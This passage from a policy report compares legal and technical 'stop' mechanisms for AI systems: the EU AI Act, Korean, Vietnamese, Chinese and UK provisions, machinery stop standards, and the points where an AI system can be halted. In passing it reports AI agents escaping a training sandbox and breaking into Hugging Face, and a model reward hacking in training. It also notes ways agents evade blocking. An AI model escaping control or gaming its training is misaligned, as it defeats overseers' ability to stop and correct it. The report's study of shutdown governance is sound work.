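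Each phrase of the provision leaves room for argument. "Intervene" and "interrupt" are joined by "or", so a provider could say that a way to correct the system midway is enough. The more natural reading is that the overseer may choose either, so both must be available. But the list of things overseers must be able to do begins with "as appropriate and proportionate", and a provider whose system only ranks job applications could reasonably argue that a stop button would add little, since the overseer can already ignore the ranking.

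A "similar procedure" is even vaguer, because a button is a device and a procedure is a series of steps. In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), explains the phrase as a mechanism for deactivating the system "and/or an associated procedure". To meet this requirement, AESIA lists a governance arrangement with a human in or on the loop rather than a technical control. On that reading, a written instruction to phone the IT department could qualify. The word "similar" should rule out the worst cases, such as a procedure that takes hours, because pressing a button takes one action. But the Act sets no time limit, so this would have to be argued case by case.

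The Act does not define "safe state" or explain how a system reaches one. Its vocabulary resembles that of EU machinery law, but it does not import any definition of a stop from that law. For the smart insulin pump that AESIA's guide uses as an example, pressing stop could freeze the dose at its last value, return the pump to a standard rate, or end delivery altogether. All three halt the AI, but ending delivery could endanger the patient within hours, and so could freezing the dose if that dose was the mistake that made someone press the button. Perez adds that, for an agent, whether the state is safe depends on which parts of the system stopped and what was preserved at each step, and the Act covers neither.

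None of this applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, did not change the wording of the stop provision but postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

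### Why no authority can press it

Several other EU provisions can lead to a halt, and most of them work on a product's place in the market.

| Provision | Who acts | On what ground | What is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4)(e) | The deployer's overseer | The overseer's own judgement | The running system |
| Article 20 | The provider | Reason to think the system breaches the Act | The system, which the provider may fix, withdraw, disable or recall |
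| Article 26(5) | The deployer | Reason to think that use according to the instructions may present a risk | The deployer's own use |
| Article 79 | A national authority, through the operator | A risk from a system that breaches the Act | Market availability, with recall possible |
| Article 82 | A national authority, through the operator | A risk from a high-risk system that complies with the Act | Whatever "appropriate measures" cover |
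| Article 83 | A national authority | Missing paperwork or marking that persists | Market availability, with recall possible |
| Article 93(1)(c) | The Commission, through the model's provider | The Commission finds it necessary and appropriate | A general-purpose model's availability |
| Code of Practice, Measure 4.2 | A provider that signed the code | Its own finding that a systemic risk is not acceptable | The model's availability |

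The AI Act follows the pattern of European product-safety law, in which an authority protects the public by having dangerous products taken off the market. The authority gives orders to the company and does not operate the product itself. Under Article 79, the company must correct, withdraw or recall the system within the period the authority sets, up to 15 working days. The authority imposes its own restrictions only if the company fails to act adequately.

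NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a law firm's briefing from July 2026, nevertheless counts Article 79(5) among the EU's "kill switch powers". This is partly right. The Act's definition of a recall includes "taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system that deployers already have, so an authority can eventually have a running system turned off. But it must first carry out an evaluation and allow time for correction. NEPIC also questions how the power would work where the AI runs outside the EU but causes harm inside it.

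The authority has no power over the stop in Article 14. Perez points out that Articles 82 and 83 do not mention that stop, and that none of the EU's supervisory bodies may invoke it. The authority's powers are connected to the stop only through the provider's technical documentation, which has to assess the oversight measures. An authority can restrict or recall a system whose documentation is missing, so it could act against a provider that never documented the stop, but it could not order an overseer to use an existing one.

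A defender of the Act could reply that a hospital's staff know which patients depend on a system and a government official does not. That is a good reason to let the deployer stop the system, but a weaker reason to leave the authority without the power to issue an emergency order when the deployer refuses to act or does not notice the problem.

The deployer's duty to suspend doesn't fill the gap. It applies when the deployer has reason to think that following the provider's instructions may still create a risk. The deployer suspends only its own use, so the same system keeps running for every other customer. The deployer must inform the provider and the authority, but none of them has to confirm that the system has stopped running.

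The duty to provide the stop can also fall on a firm that is poorly placed to fulfil it. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or modifies it substantially, normally becomes its provider. The original developer may still be running the underlying model, but the Act then requires it only to give the new provider information, technical access and other help, mainly for proving compliance.

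The Commission "may request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, the kind that underlies most agents. Although this is worded as a request, a provider that fails to comply faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the measures concern availability on the market, they are poorly suited to an unreleased model, such as the one behind the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

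The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show compliance, treats humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" as a systemic risk. Signatories promise to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its risks are not acceptable, but each signatory decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable.

### How far standards make a "safe state" measurable

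The details that the Act omits may come from technical standards. A joint AI committee of two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, is drafting one on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. Once the EU has cited a finished standard of this kind, authorities and courts presume that a company meeting it also meets the matching legal requirement, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. In December 2025, AESIA's guide still listed human oversight in the same draft as logging and transparency. By August 2026, human oversight had its own draft, which Germany's standards institute, DIN, published as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Public comment closed on 7 October.

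DIN sells the draft for about €105 and publishes the table of contents free. The headings list four things an overseer must be able to do. Three of these, to disregard, override or reverse an output, repeat Article 14. The fourth is "safe state transition", which is a better phrase than the Act's because it treats reaching the state as a separate function. The clause is about a page long at most. Another heading, "Reaction timeframe", is in the part on risk management, which suggests that each provider will set a time for its own system instead of meeting a common limit. Another clause covers systems where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible.

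The draft standard is unlikely to set a common numerical test for a safe state. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British page for the same draft, describes the draft as "not specific to any particular sector", and a single test could hardly suit both an insulin pump and a credit scorer. At most, such a standard can probably require each provider to specify the safe state of its own system, so that somebody can check whether the system reaches it, which would still improve on the Act.

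The timetable may limit how much the comments improve the draft. CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that, as an exceptional and temporary measure, AI standards could skip the final vote if the public enquiry went well. Comments from the enquiry would then be held until the next version. If the oversight standard takes this route, an objection that "safe state" is too vague could come too late to change the first edition.

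The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define a safe state as one "that does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control" in *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), also known as TS 8200. Read literally, this definition is far too strict, because nearly every shutdown has some unwanted consequence, even if it is only that a user loses access to a chat window. The specification sets no threshold for how bad a consequence must be to count.

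Its treatment of doubt is more useful. It counts any state that is not safe as unsafe, and a note adds that uncertain states are unsafe too. An agent has therefore not reached a safe state if nobody can tell whether it is still acting. By this measure, Drift was not in a safe state on 20 August 2025, when Salesloft had cut the connection to Salesforce but nobody yet knew that the intruder also held tokens for another Drift product. A statute that adopted this rule would put the burden on the company to show that a system had stopped.

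Under TS 8200, an AI system is controllable if it can show its state to a controller, and can accept and carry out instructions that change that state. A controller is an authorised human or another external agent, and the specification leaves open who it should be. Designers should identify the target states in advance, and testers should verify that the system can reach them. To be checkable, each state should be observable (for example, through logs), reachable through defined operations, and long-lasting enough to test. A regulator could fairly easily turn these criteria into questions for a developer.

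Some parts of the specification suit a shutdown less well. It says that the states of a deep-learning system can never be fully listed in advance. It also says that some side effects of changing state cannot be reversed, but it leaves designers to consider them. When a system fails to reach its target state, the specification allows it to return to its original state and either retry or stay there. This rule is sensible for a machine changing speed, but it would allow a system that fails to stop to keep running, so a legal clause based on TS 8200 would need a different rule for failure.

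TS 8200 is mainly guidance, and none of the seven laws in Perez's survey makes it binding. A second international text, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was still a draft when its enquiry closed in February 2026.

### Korea, Vietnam and China

Korea comes closest to letting a public authority demand an immediate stop. Its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has provided for "emergency shutdown" since 2020. Under Article 60, if a shutdown is necessary "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies", the head of any central government agency may ask those who develop, use or provide the technology to activate it, and they must comply unless they have good cause not to. The government can therefore act before anybody is hurt, and need not prove that the company broke a rule. The shutdown covers both the operation of the technology and the supply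 of services to outsiders.

The weak point is that Article 60 does not require companies to build a shutdown capability. The minister responsible may only publish what an emergency shutdown should involve and recommend that companies adopt it. A company that never built a shutdown function could therefore offer its absence as good cause for not activating it. Perez objects instead that a power spread over the whole central government, with no institution dedicated to it, could hardly work in an actual emergency. Spreading the power does let the agency that first sees a danger act on it, but each agency may also assume that another will act.

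Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, did not solve either problem. It lets the minister investigate a company and then order it to end a violation. The Act mentions emergency shutdown once, in a provision that funds research into how to implement shutdown.

Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibilities more clearly. Under Article 12, when a serious incident occurs, developers and providers must promptly "rectify, temporarily suspend, or recall the system" and notify the authorities, while deployers and users must record the incident, report it and help with the response. The competent state agencies can also require the AI system itself to be suspended, recalled or reassessed "when necessary", whether or not the company has already acted.

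Because "rectify" is one of the company's options, a developer that installs a fix while the system keeps running has arguably met its own duty. Article 12 also applies only after an incident. For systems that were running before the law took effect, Article 35 lets the state act earlier. During a transition period of twelve months, or eighteen in healthcare, education and finance, the authority can have such a system suspended or terminated if it decides that the system poses a risk of serious harm. Under these two articles, Vietnam can therefore stop an old system because of a risk but has to wait for an incident before stopping a new one. Nothing about AI justifies that difference, which looks like an accident of drafting.

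China's 2026 measures on human-like interactive AI services, in force since July, require the provider to act first. Under Article 24, a provider that discovers a "major security threat" in its service must limit functions or stop providing the service to users. This duty applies only to the service, so a provider that closed its companion app but left the model running for other products would have complied. The provider must also store the relevant records. According to Perez, none of the other laws in force specifies, even partly, what a stop must preserve.

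Chinese regulators intervene at a later stage. Article 30 lets them order a provider to stop the service if it refuses to make corrections or if the circumstances are serious, with fines of up to 200,000 yuan where people's lives or health are harmed. Other articles require the provider to set security requirements for ending a service and to notify users before ending it. These rules address winding down a service more practically than anything in the AI Act. But a provider facing a major threat would have to reconcile notifying users in advance with stopping the service, and the measures do not give either priority.

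### Britain's "last-resort" clause

In Britain, Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed the most detailed stop provision in this section, as an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI, the campaign group that published *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, worked with him on it. Eleven other Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs sponsored it.

The text, in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, would have allowed regulations to give the Secretary of State the power to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems "used or deployed" by a data centre. The trigger was an "AI security or operational emergency". The minister needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

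1. Something had compromised the security or operation of a relevant network or information system.
2. An AI system used or deployed by a data centre had caused or contributed to this.
3. The compromise posed a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to life.

This trigger is better than the one in the American AI Kill Switch Act in that it could apply before a catastrophe happened. But it is also narrower, because "used or deployed" meant available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom, or to those who run essential services. A model still in testing would not have qualified, so the clause would have missed an escape like that of OpenAI's agents in July, even if they had attacked a British hospital from a British data centre.

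Whoever used the power would have had to report to Parliament within seven days. If the minister made the regulations, those regulations would also have had to impose duties on data centres that train, deploy or run AI. Operators would have needed equipment to comply with a direction and a secure channel for receiving one. They would also have had to rehearse regularly for an emergency, to check that they could safely receive and carry out a shutdown direction. Before reopening after a shutdown, they would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another.

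The exercises are the best idea in Sobel's clause, because neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor any of the stop provisions in the EU, Korea, Vietnam and China requires a rehearsal. The clause did not specify how often to hold them or what counted as success. Another clause proposed in the same debate, in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would have made organisations document the results of regular security tests and give them to the regulator on request. Sobel's clause did not require this for its exercises, although a regulator would want to see a record of failed drills.

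The clause would also have allowed regulations to empower the minister, or a person the minister chose, to close premises and "turn off systems". This power depended on a reasonable belief that someone had committed an offence, was committing one or was about to. The offence was failing to meet the duties placed on data centres. The clause listed duties concerning equipment, channels, exercises and reopening, but no duty to obey a shutdown direction. Unless the regulations added that duty, an operator that met all the listed ones could have refused a direction and argued that it had committed no offence.

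The powers were labelled "last-resort", but the clause did not require the minister to try a smaller measure first or consider others who depended on the same building. Shutting down a data centre also stops every unrelated customer's work there, possibly including a hospital's. An operator could apply to the High Court for relief, including compensation, but only after officials had used their powers to close premises or turn systems off.

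The House of Commons had not considered Sobel's clause by 3 June 2026. It debated the clause with a group of others on 16 June, but probably did not adopt it. The Bill then went to the House of Lords, and UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) records the changes that members had proposed there by 21 August. In early September, ministers were still exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026).

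## How machinery standards define a stop

The EU AI Act's "stop" button resembles the one on a factory machine, but engineers who build factory machines use much more exact definitions of a stop. The basic definitions, called stop categories, are in clause 9.2.2 of IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines. The categories differ in when, if ever, the machine removes power from its actuators, which are mechanisms that produce motion, such as motors or hydraulic cylinders.

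*Stop Categories*, a guide from the blog Machinery Safety 101, compares the international wording with that of two North American standards, NFPA 79 from the American National Fire Protection Association and Canada's CSA C22.2 No. 301. The three texts define the categories in almost the same words.

### Categories 0, 1 and 2

A category 0 stop removes power from the actuators immediately. IEC 60204-1 calls this an uncontrolled stop, because the machine no longer has electrical power to guide its motion. A category 1 stop is controlled. The machine uses power to come to rest and removes the power once it is still. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on afterwards.

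| Category | Power during the stop | Motion | Power at standstill | Remaining hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off | Continues until friction, a brake or an obstacle ends it | Off | Coasting parts, and loads that only power was holding |
| 1 | On | Slows under control | Off | A control fault during the slowdown, and then loads that only power was holding |
| 2 | On | Slows under control | On | A fault or stray command that restarts motion |

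The numbers do not rank the stops by safety. They are also unrelated to the "categories" that engineers use when designing safety circuits, and the guide warns against confusing the two.

A robot arm shows the practical difference between categories 0 and 1. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, an arm in a category 0 stop can leave its programmed path, because each joint brakes as fast as it can. In a category 1 stop, the arm continues along the path until it stands still. That makes its movement easier to predict, but only if the controls work. The manufacturer therefore uses category 0 when the safety-related part of the control system has failed.

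### Three machines

To choose a category, a designer assesses the risks and then lists what should start and stop each part of the machine, including after foreseeable failures and misuse. The parts don't all have to stop together. In the guide's example, an emergency stop halts all motion but leaves the lubricant pump running.

Category 0 is the best choice for a light, level conveyor that carries empty cardboard boxes. The belt is slow and has little inertia, so friction stops it almost as soon as the motor loses power, and nothing falls. A controlled stop would save a fraction of a second at most, and it would depend on a working controller. A sloped belt would need a brake, because it could run backwards without power when loaded.

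A machine that normally stops in another way may also need a category 0 stop in some circumstances. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* (2024) gives the example of a fire, when people need to get out at once.

Suppose a circular saw blade weighs 10 kilograms, has a radius of 0.3 metres and turns at 3,000 revolutions a minute, or about 314 radians a second. If the blade is treated as a solid disc, its moment of inertia (its resistance to a change in rotation) is ½ × 10 × 0.3², or 0.45 kg·m². The stopping time is the moment of inertia multiplied by the speed and divided by the torque that opposes the rotation.

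Friction alone supplies 2 newton-metres and stops the blade in about 71 seconds. If the motor also brakes the blade, raising the total to 20 newton-metres, it stops in about 7 seconds. Cutting the power at once would leave a sharp blade spinning for an extra minute, so a category 1 stop, which brakes the blade before cutting the power, is the better choice. The guide recommends category 1 for any machine that would otherwise coast or that would stop sooner under control.

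A mechanical brake would make category 0 possible again. Some brakes use a spring that clamps when the electricity goes off, so they work even in a power cut, when electrical braking may not. A note in IEC 60204-1 does not specify the state of any mechanical or hydraulic brake during an "uncontrolled" stop, so the stop can still be braked.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), requires woodworking machinery to have an automatic brake if someone could touch the tool while it slows to a stop. It also requires a guard to stay locked until the danger has passed if an operator could otherwise open it and reach a dangerous part before that part stops.

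A hoist's motor holds a heavy load two metres above the floor. A category 0 stop drops the load unless a brake catches it. Even a brake that takes a fifth of a second to grip lets the load fall about 20 centimetres (½ × 9.8 × 0.2²), and then has to stop the moving load. A category 2 stop keeps the load up as long as the power and the controls work, which is adequate for a pause in ordinary work.

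For an emergency, the designer can add a mechanical brake and use a category 1 stop, in which the motor brings the load to rest and the machine removes power from the motor only after the brake has taken the weight. The hoist needs the brake in any case, because the Regulation does not allow a load to fall when the electricity supply fails.

Material in a machine can store energy too. Control Design describes mills that roll cold metal under high tension. A category 1 stop lets the mill reduce the tension gradually, while an abrupt loss of power leaves the metal tight and liable to break.

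### The rules for an emergency stop

The stop categories describe how a machine stops. A separate standard, ISO 13850 (*Safety of machinery*, 2015), covers what an emergency stop must do. It applies to all machines except hand-held or hand-operated ones and those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

A single human action, such as pressing a button or pulling a cord, starts the stop. The stop function must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode. It must not impair other protective functions, such as the release of trapped people or fire suppression. The machine must then halt its dangerous movements without further human help and without creating new hazards.

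The emergency stop command stays in force until someone resets it by hand. Until then, no start command can have any effect on the stopped operations. The reset itself must not start the machine, so someone must decide separately to start it. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), the previous edition, was the first to make manual reset compulsory. It also required the device to latch mechanically, which is why a red emergency button stays down after someone presses it.

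A less familiar rule is at least as important for anyone drafting a law. The designer must ensure that a person can decide whether to press the button without having to consider the effects. This means the designer has to make all the difficult choices in advance, such as how fast the machine slows down, which stop category to use and whether parts must stop in sequence. No standard can make a bystander act, as the escalator accident near Boston showed, but this rule removes one good reason to hesitate.

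ISO 13850 also requires each emergency stop device to have a defined "span of control", the section of machinery that it halts. The span is normally the whole machine, but designers may divide it where, for instance, stopping all linked machinery could create more hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. Spans may overlap, but each must be clearly defined and identifiable, so that a worker can tell which part of a production line a button will stop.

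An emergency stop is only a backup. The standard forbids designers from using it in place of guards and other safeguards, because it depends on a person noticing the danger and reaching the button in time.

ISO began a periodic review of the 2015 edition in October 2025, so some of these details may change.

### Why an emergency stop must end with the power off

*Stop Categories* reports that IEC 60204-1, ISO 13850 and NFPA 79 all limit emergency stops to categories 0 and 1. The machine may use power to slow down, but it must then remove power from the actuators.

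A category 2 stop could be dangerous in an emergency because only the controls keep the machine still afterward. Those controls may be what failed, and someone may have to reach into the machine to free a colleague. Removing power from the motor prevents a faulty command from moving it.

NFPA 79 allowed only category 0 until its 2002 revision added category 1, according to Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops*. The article explains that after a sudden loss of power, a machine keeps moving until friction overcomes its inertia. Its mechanisms can fall out of step, and the continued motion can cause or worsen injuries. The saw example shows that for some machines the quickest removal of power is not the safest stop, contrary to the assumption behind the older rule. Most emergency stops now start a category 1 stop, according to an article in Control Design.

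Some machines may need power to remain safe. A magnetic chuck, for example, grips a workpiece with a magnet and may release it if the power goes off. ISO 13850 largely addresses this by noting that auxiliary equipment such as magnetic chucks and brakes may have to keep operating. The limit applies to power for the actuators, which cause motion, and does not require cutting power to the whole machine.

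The guide reports one exception to the limit, stating that CSA C22.2 No. 301, the Canadian standard for industrial electrical machinery, permits category 2 for emergency stops. The evidence for this is thin because the guide quotes the standard's definition of category 2 but no clause allowing category 2 emergency stops.

Even if the exception exists, it is probably of little use. *Emergency-stops* (Marmora, 2018) quotes another Canadian standard, CSA Z432, which covers machinery safeguarding in general. CSA Z432 requires an emergency stop to comply fully with NFPA 79, ISO 13850 and IEC 60204-1, and to "remove drive power from the machine actuators". Electromechanical components must make the final disconnection, so a software command alone would not be enough. A manufacturer that followed both Canadian standards would still have to cut the power.

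Browne (2025), in *A First Look at Key Changes Impacting Manufacturers and Electrical Inspectors*, explains that certification agencies did not adopt the first edition of CSA C22.2 No. 301, published in 2016, because problems emerged after publication. A second edition followed in late 2023. Intertek's *Standards Update Notice* (2024) lists its changes, and none concerns the stop categories, so any permission in the first edition to leave the power on may remain. But the new edition refers manufacturers to CSA Z432 for safeguarding. The exception most likely reflects a mismatch between the two Canadian standards rather than a considered Canadian view that emergency stops can leave the power on.

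### The same distinctions in EU law

Standards are usually voluntary, but the EU has put the main distinctions between types of stop into binding law. The Machinery Directive of 2006 and the Machinery Regulation, which replaces it in January 2027, both distinguish normal, operational and emergency stops. According to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace-safety agency, manufacturers may sell machinery only if it meets the requirements in the Regulation's Annex III.

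For a normal stop, the machine needs a control that brings it safely to a standstill. The stop control has priority over the start controls. Once the machine or its dangerous functions have stopped, the energy supply to the actuators must be cut off. Categories 0 and 1 fit this description.

An operational stop is the exception to the rule about energy. If the work requires a stop that leaves the actuators powered, the machine must monitor and maintain the stopped condition. This is category 2 with an extra safeguard. A machine that stopped with its motor on but did not check that it stayed still would not comply.

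The emergency-stop provision closely follows ISO 13850. The device must stop the dangerous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks". The stop command lasts until someone deliberately releases the device, and releasing it may only permit a restart, not trigger one. NIST's *A Guide to the EU Machinery Directive*, which describes a version of the Directive from before 2006, already includes these last two requirements.

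Neither law uses the category numbers, and the emergency-stop provision doesn't mention cutting power. A manufacturer would still have only a weak argument that an emergency stop may leave the actuators on, because the Regulation allows a powered stop only "for operational reasons", and an emergency is not one.

Manufacturers also have a strong incentive to follow the standards, because meeting those that the EU has formally cited creates a presumption of compliance, as it does under the AI Act. Mahler (2024) explains in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* that the Regulation does not prescribe a technical solution, so a manufacturer may use its own design but must then demonstrate compliance another way.

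Several other provisions close gaps that a short stop clause would leave open:

- After someone gives a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping.
- A stopped part must not drift from its position in a way that creates a risk.
- Where machines work together, the stop controls must also be able to stop related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running.
- A lost or restored power supply or network connection must not create a hazard, for example by starting the machine unexpectedly.

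The provision on restarting also has a gap. Normally a person must deliberately operate a control to restart a machine, whatever caused it to stop, but a machine in automatic mode may restart without anyone's intervention if this creates no hazard. Releasing the emergency stop must not itself restart the machine. Read literally, though, the text might allow an automatic machine to restart moments later, when a sensor next triggers it. The hazard condition would prohibit this in most dangerous cases, but a drafter could remove the doubt by requiring a separate start command after every emergency stop.

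*Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) requires manufacturers to supply the equipment that users need to adjust, maintain and use a machine safely. The Regulation that replaces it adds explicitly that users must, where applicable, be able to test the safety functions.

These laws cover physical machinery, including robots that learn, but they do not require an AI company to stop a model running on its servers.

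### From categories to functions that can be tested

The stop categories describe how a whole machine stops, but in many machines an electronic drive carries out the stop by controlling how much power a motor receives. IEC 61800-5-2, the standard for safety functions in these drives, defines functions that correspond roughly to the three categories.

**Safe torque off** corresponds to category 0. The drive stops supplying any energy that could produce torque, the motor's turning force. A tester can trigger the function, send a start command and check that the motor does not respond. The function does not brake the motor or hold up a load, so the hoist would still need its mechanical brake. It also does not make the wiring safe to touch, because voltage may remain in the drive.

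**Safe stop 1** corresponds to category 1. The drive slows the motor and then activates safe torque off. In one version the drive monitors the deceleration, and in another it waits for a set time before removing the torque.

The choice of version could matter a great deal for the saw. Suppose the designer sets the timer to 8 seconds because the blade normally stops in 7. If a fault then halves the total braking torque to 10 newton-metres, the blade will still be turning at about 1,300 revolutions a minute when the timer runs out. The drive will remove the torque as specified, and the blade will coast for another half a minute. A drive that monitored the deceleration could detect the fault in the first seconds and apply a mechanical brake. Schneider Electric's documentation for one drive with this kind of limit describes the controlled stop as "not safety-relevant" and tells users to keep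 people out of the area while the machine coasts down.

**Safe stop 2** corresponds to category 2. The drive slows the motor, then keeps it powered and monitors its position. This monitored standstill is called safe operating stop. If the motor moves further than a set limit, the drive reacts to the fault, typically by removing the torque. Safe stop 2 is one way to meet the EU's requirement to monitor and maintain an operational stop. A tester can push against the stopped shaft, measure how far it moves and check that the drive reacts at the limit.

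Manufacturers don't always match stop categories to the corresponding safe stop functions. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes the company's category 2 stops as either safe stop 1 or safe stop 2, although safe stop 1 normally ends with the torque off. A buyer who needs to know whether an arm still has power after it stops should ask directly rather than rely on the category number. Other standards address how reliably each function must work.

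### What makes the definitions precise

Each stop category is defined in terms of power to the actuators, which an inspector can measure. The AI Kill Switch Act does not tie "shut down" to any comparable physical quantity, so a company and a regulator could examine the same servers and disagree about whether the system had been shut down.

The definitions also give an order of events. In a category 0 stop, the saw loses power while it is still moving, whereas a category 1 stop removes power only after the saw has stopped. The saw ends up still and without power in both cases, so inspecting it afterwards would not show which stop had occurred, but a recording of power and speed over time would.

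Finally, each definition has an end state that an inspector can observe. The machine ends up stationary in all three categories, with its actuators unpowered in categories 0 and 1 and still powered in category 2. "Stationary" needs a tolerance because no measurement shows exactly zero movement, and the position limit in safe stop 2 provides one.

The stop categories set no time limit, because no single number would suit both a conveyor and a saw. The general emergency-stop provision in EU law sets none either. It requires a stop "as quickly as possible", which is about as vague as "promptly" in California's SB 1047. Specific values come from the manufacturer's risk assessment or from a standard for one type of machine, and that standard takes precedence over the general ones where they differ. A legislature could do the same by defining the stop in the statute and leaving the number of seconds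 to a more specific rule.

A stop can meet a precise definition and still be unsafe. If someone cuts the power to a hoist that has no brake, the load will crash to the floor, but the hoist will still have performed a category 0 stop. The hoist is unlawful because it violates a separate requirement that nothing the machine is holding may fall.

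## Which parts of an AI system must stop

Every emergency stop on a machine has a defined span of control, the section of machinery that it halts. A shutdown law similarly needs to list the parts of an AI system that must stop, which this report calls stop points. Different firms usually control these stop points, and halting one rarely halts the rest.

The table starts from the six places Perez lists and adds the training run, the cloud account and copies of the weights that other people hold. The last column has suggested statutory wording for each.

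| Stop point | Who controls it | What a halt ends | What keeps running | Words that would cover it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | The developer, sometimes on rented machines | Further changes to the weights | Saved and finished versions of the model | "any training of the model, including tasks it performs during training" |
| Inference servers | The model provider, or a cloud firm that hosts the model | New outputs | The agent's program and requests it has already sent | "all generation of outputs by the model, at every location" |
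| Agent's program | The business using the agent, or the platform it rents | New steps by that program | The model, and other agents that the program started | "every program that carries out the model's outputs, and every agent it has started" |
| Credentials and tools | The business, and each firm that issued a key | Access to one account or service | The program, which may try another route | "every credential issued to the system or obtained by it" |
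| Cloud account | The cloud firm and its customer | Everything in that account | Copies in other accounts or on the customer's own machines | "all computing resources supplied for the system" |
| Chips and power | The data centre's operator | All computing on that equipment | Copies elsewhere | "the processors on which the system runs, and their power supply" |
| Copies held by others | Whoever holds each copy | That copy | Every other copy | "any person who runs or hosts a copy of the model" |

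### The training run and the inference servers

A developer can normally halt its own training run. Perez reports that Anthropic rolled back training of its Mythos Preview model in February 2026, after finding that the model had learned to score well without doing its tasks as intended. Developers can roll back training because they save copies of the weights as it proceeds. Those copies remain usable after the run stops, so a statute should specify whether the developer may run them.

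The word "pause" also needs a careful definition. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the company's "Critical" risk level for hacking. It paused "internal activities involving Astra" that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments, where development continued. Under a law that only required a developer to "pause" a dangerous model, OpenAI could have argued that it had complied.

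Training also overlaps with inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, often with real software tools, and the training process adjusts its weights according to the results. A training run can therefore contain working agents. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that got out of a training sandbox and onto the internet. A law limited to "deployed" systems would not have covered that agent.

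Ending customers' access would not have helped in that case either, or in the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that primarily drove the break-in was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release, so it had no customers to cut off. "Stop inference", one of the capabilities in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, fits both cases better. Stopping inference would also interrupt reinforcement learning, which needs the model's outputs, even if a court decided that "shut down" does not cover training.

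The inference servers are probably the most effective place to stop agents already in use, because many agents depend on a few models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents and found that almost all of them relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. These three companies could therefore cut off the model outputs that most of these agents need. But nine of the 30 let customers choose among model providers, so a customer could switch to another provider's model after a halt.

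A model provider can also be more selective than a cloud firm. *Beyond Training*, a 2026 survey of controls on inference, notes that a model provider's identity checks apply to each request, while the equivalent checks on rented computing apply to a whole account. A provider that records which agent sent each request could refuse one agent's requests and keep serving the same customer's other products.

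### The agent's program and its keys

The business using an agent can usually stop the agent's program, though it may run on someone else's platform. Some developers cannot stop the program at all, because they have published its framework, the code that surrounds the model, and anyone can run that code on their own machine. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 agents had a published framework.

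This makes it harder to decide whom a law should bind. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Reed Smith lawyer Nikki Bhargava reads the federal bill as aimed at the developers of the largest models and the "initial systems builders". She says ordinary business users lack the technical ability to access these systems and build what the bill requires. She is right about the model, but business users are often the only ones who can promptly stop the program or withdraw the keys they issued. A law that exempted them entirely would leave nobody responsible for those stop points.

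Contracts could fill part of the gap. Some companies already ask their AI vendors for kill-switch terms, according to Bhargava. Perez points out that the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to sign written agreements with its suppliers about information and technical access. Those agreements only have to cover what the provider needs to comply with the Act, but a small amendment could require them to cover shutdown too.

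Revoking credentials is often the fastest way to stop an agent from doing harm, and the firm that issued a credential can do this without involving the agent's operator. However, some services accept a credential until it expires, even if the issuer has revoked it. An agent may also have credentials its operator didn't give it, which is why the wording in the table includes credentials "obtained by" the system.

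An outside service can also refuse an agent's requests, but only if it can recognise them. Of the 30 agents in the Index, seven published stable identifiers and network addresses, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets websites verify where they came from. Websites ordered to block one of the other agents would usually find it hard to comply, unless the law also required agents to identify themselves.

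### The cloud account, the chips and the power supply

Cloud firms already suspend customers' accounts, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates this control as usable now. Its main limits are that it cannot affect machines the customer owns and that the customer can move to a cloud firm in a less regulated country. Suspending an account may also stop the customer's payroll and website along with its agent.

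Cutting the power is broader still. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers disconnecting a data centre from its main and backup supplies. An outsider could check this fairly easily from the building's power use, but all other work in the building would stop too. The paper therefore recommends keeping important non-AI computing elsewhere. A narrower option is to unplug only the AI chips and verify this with cameras or an inspection.

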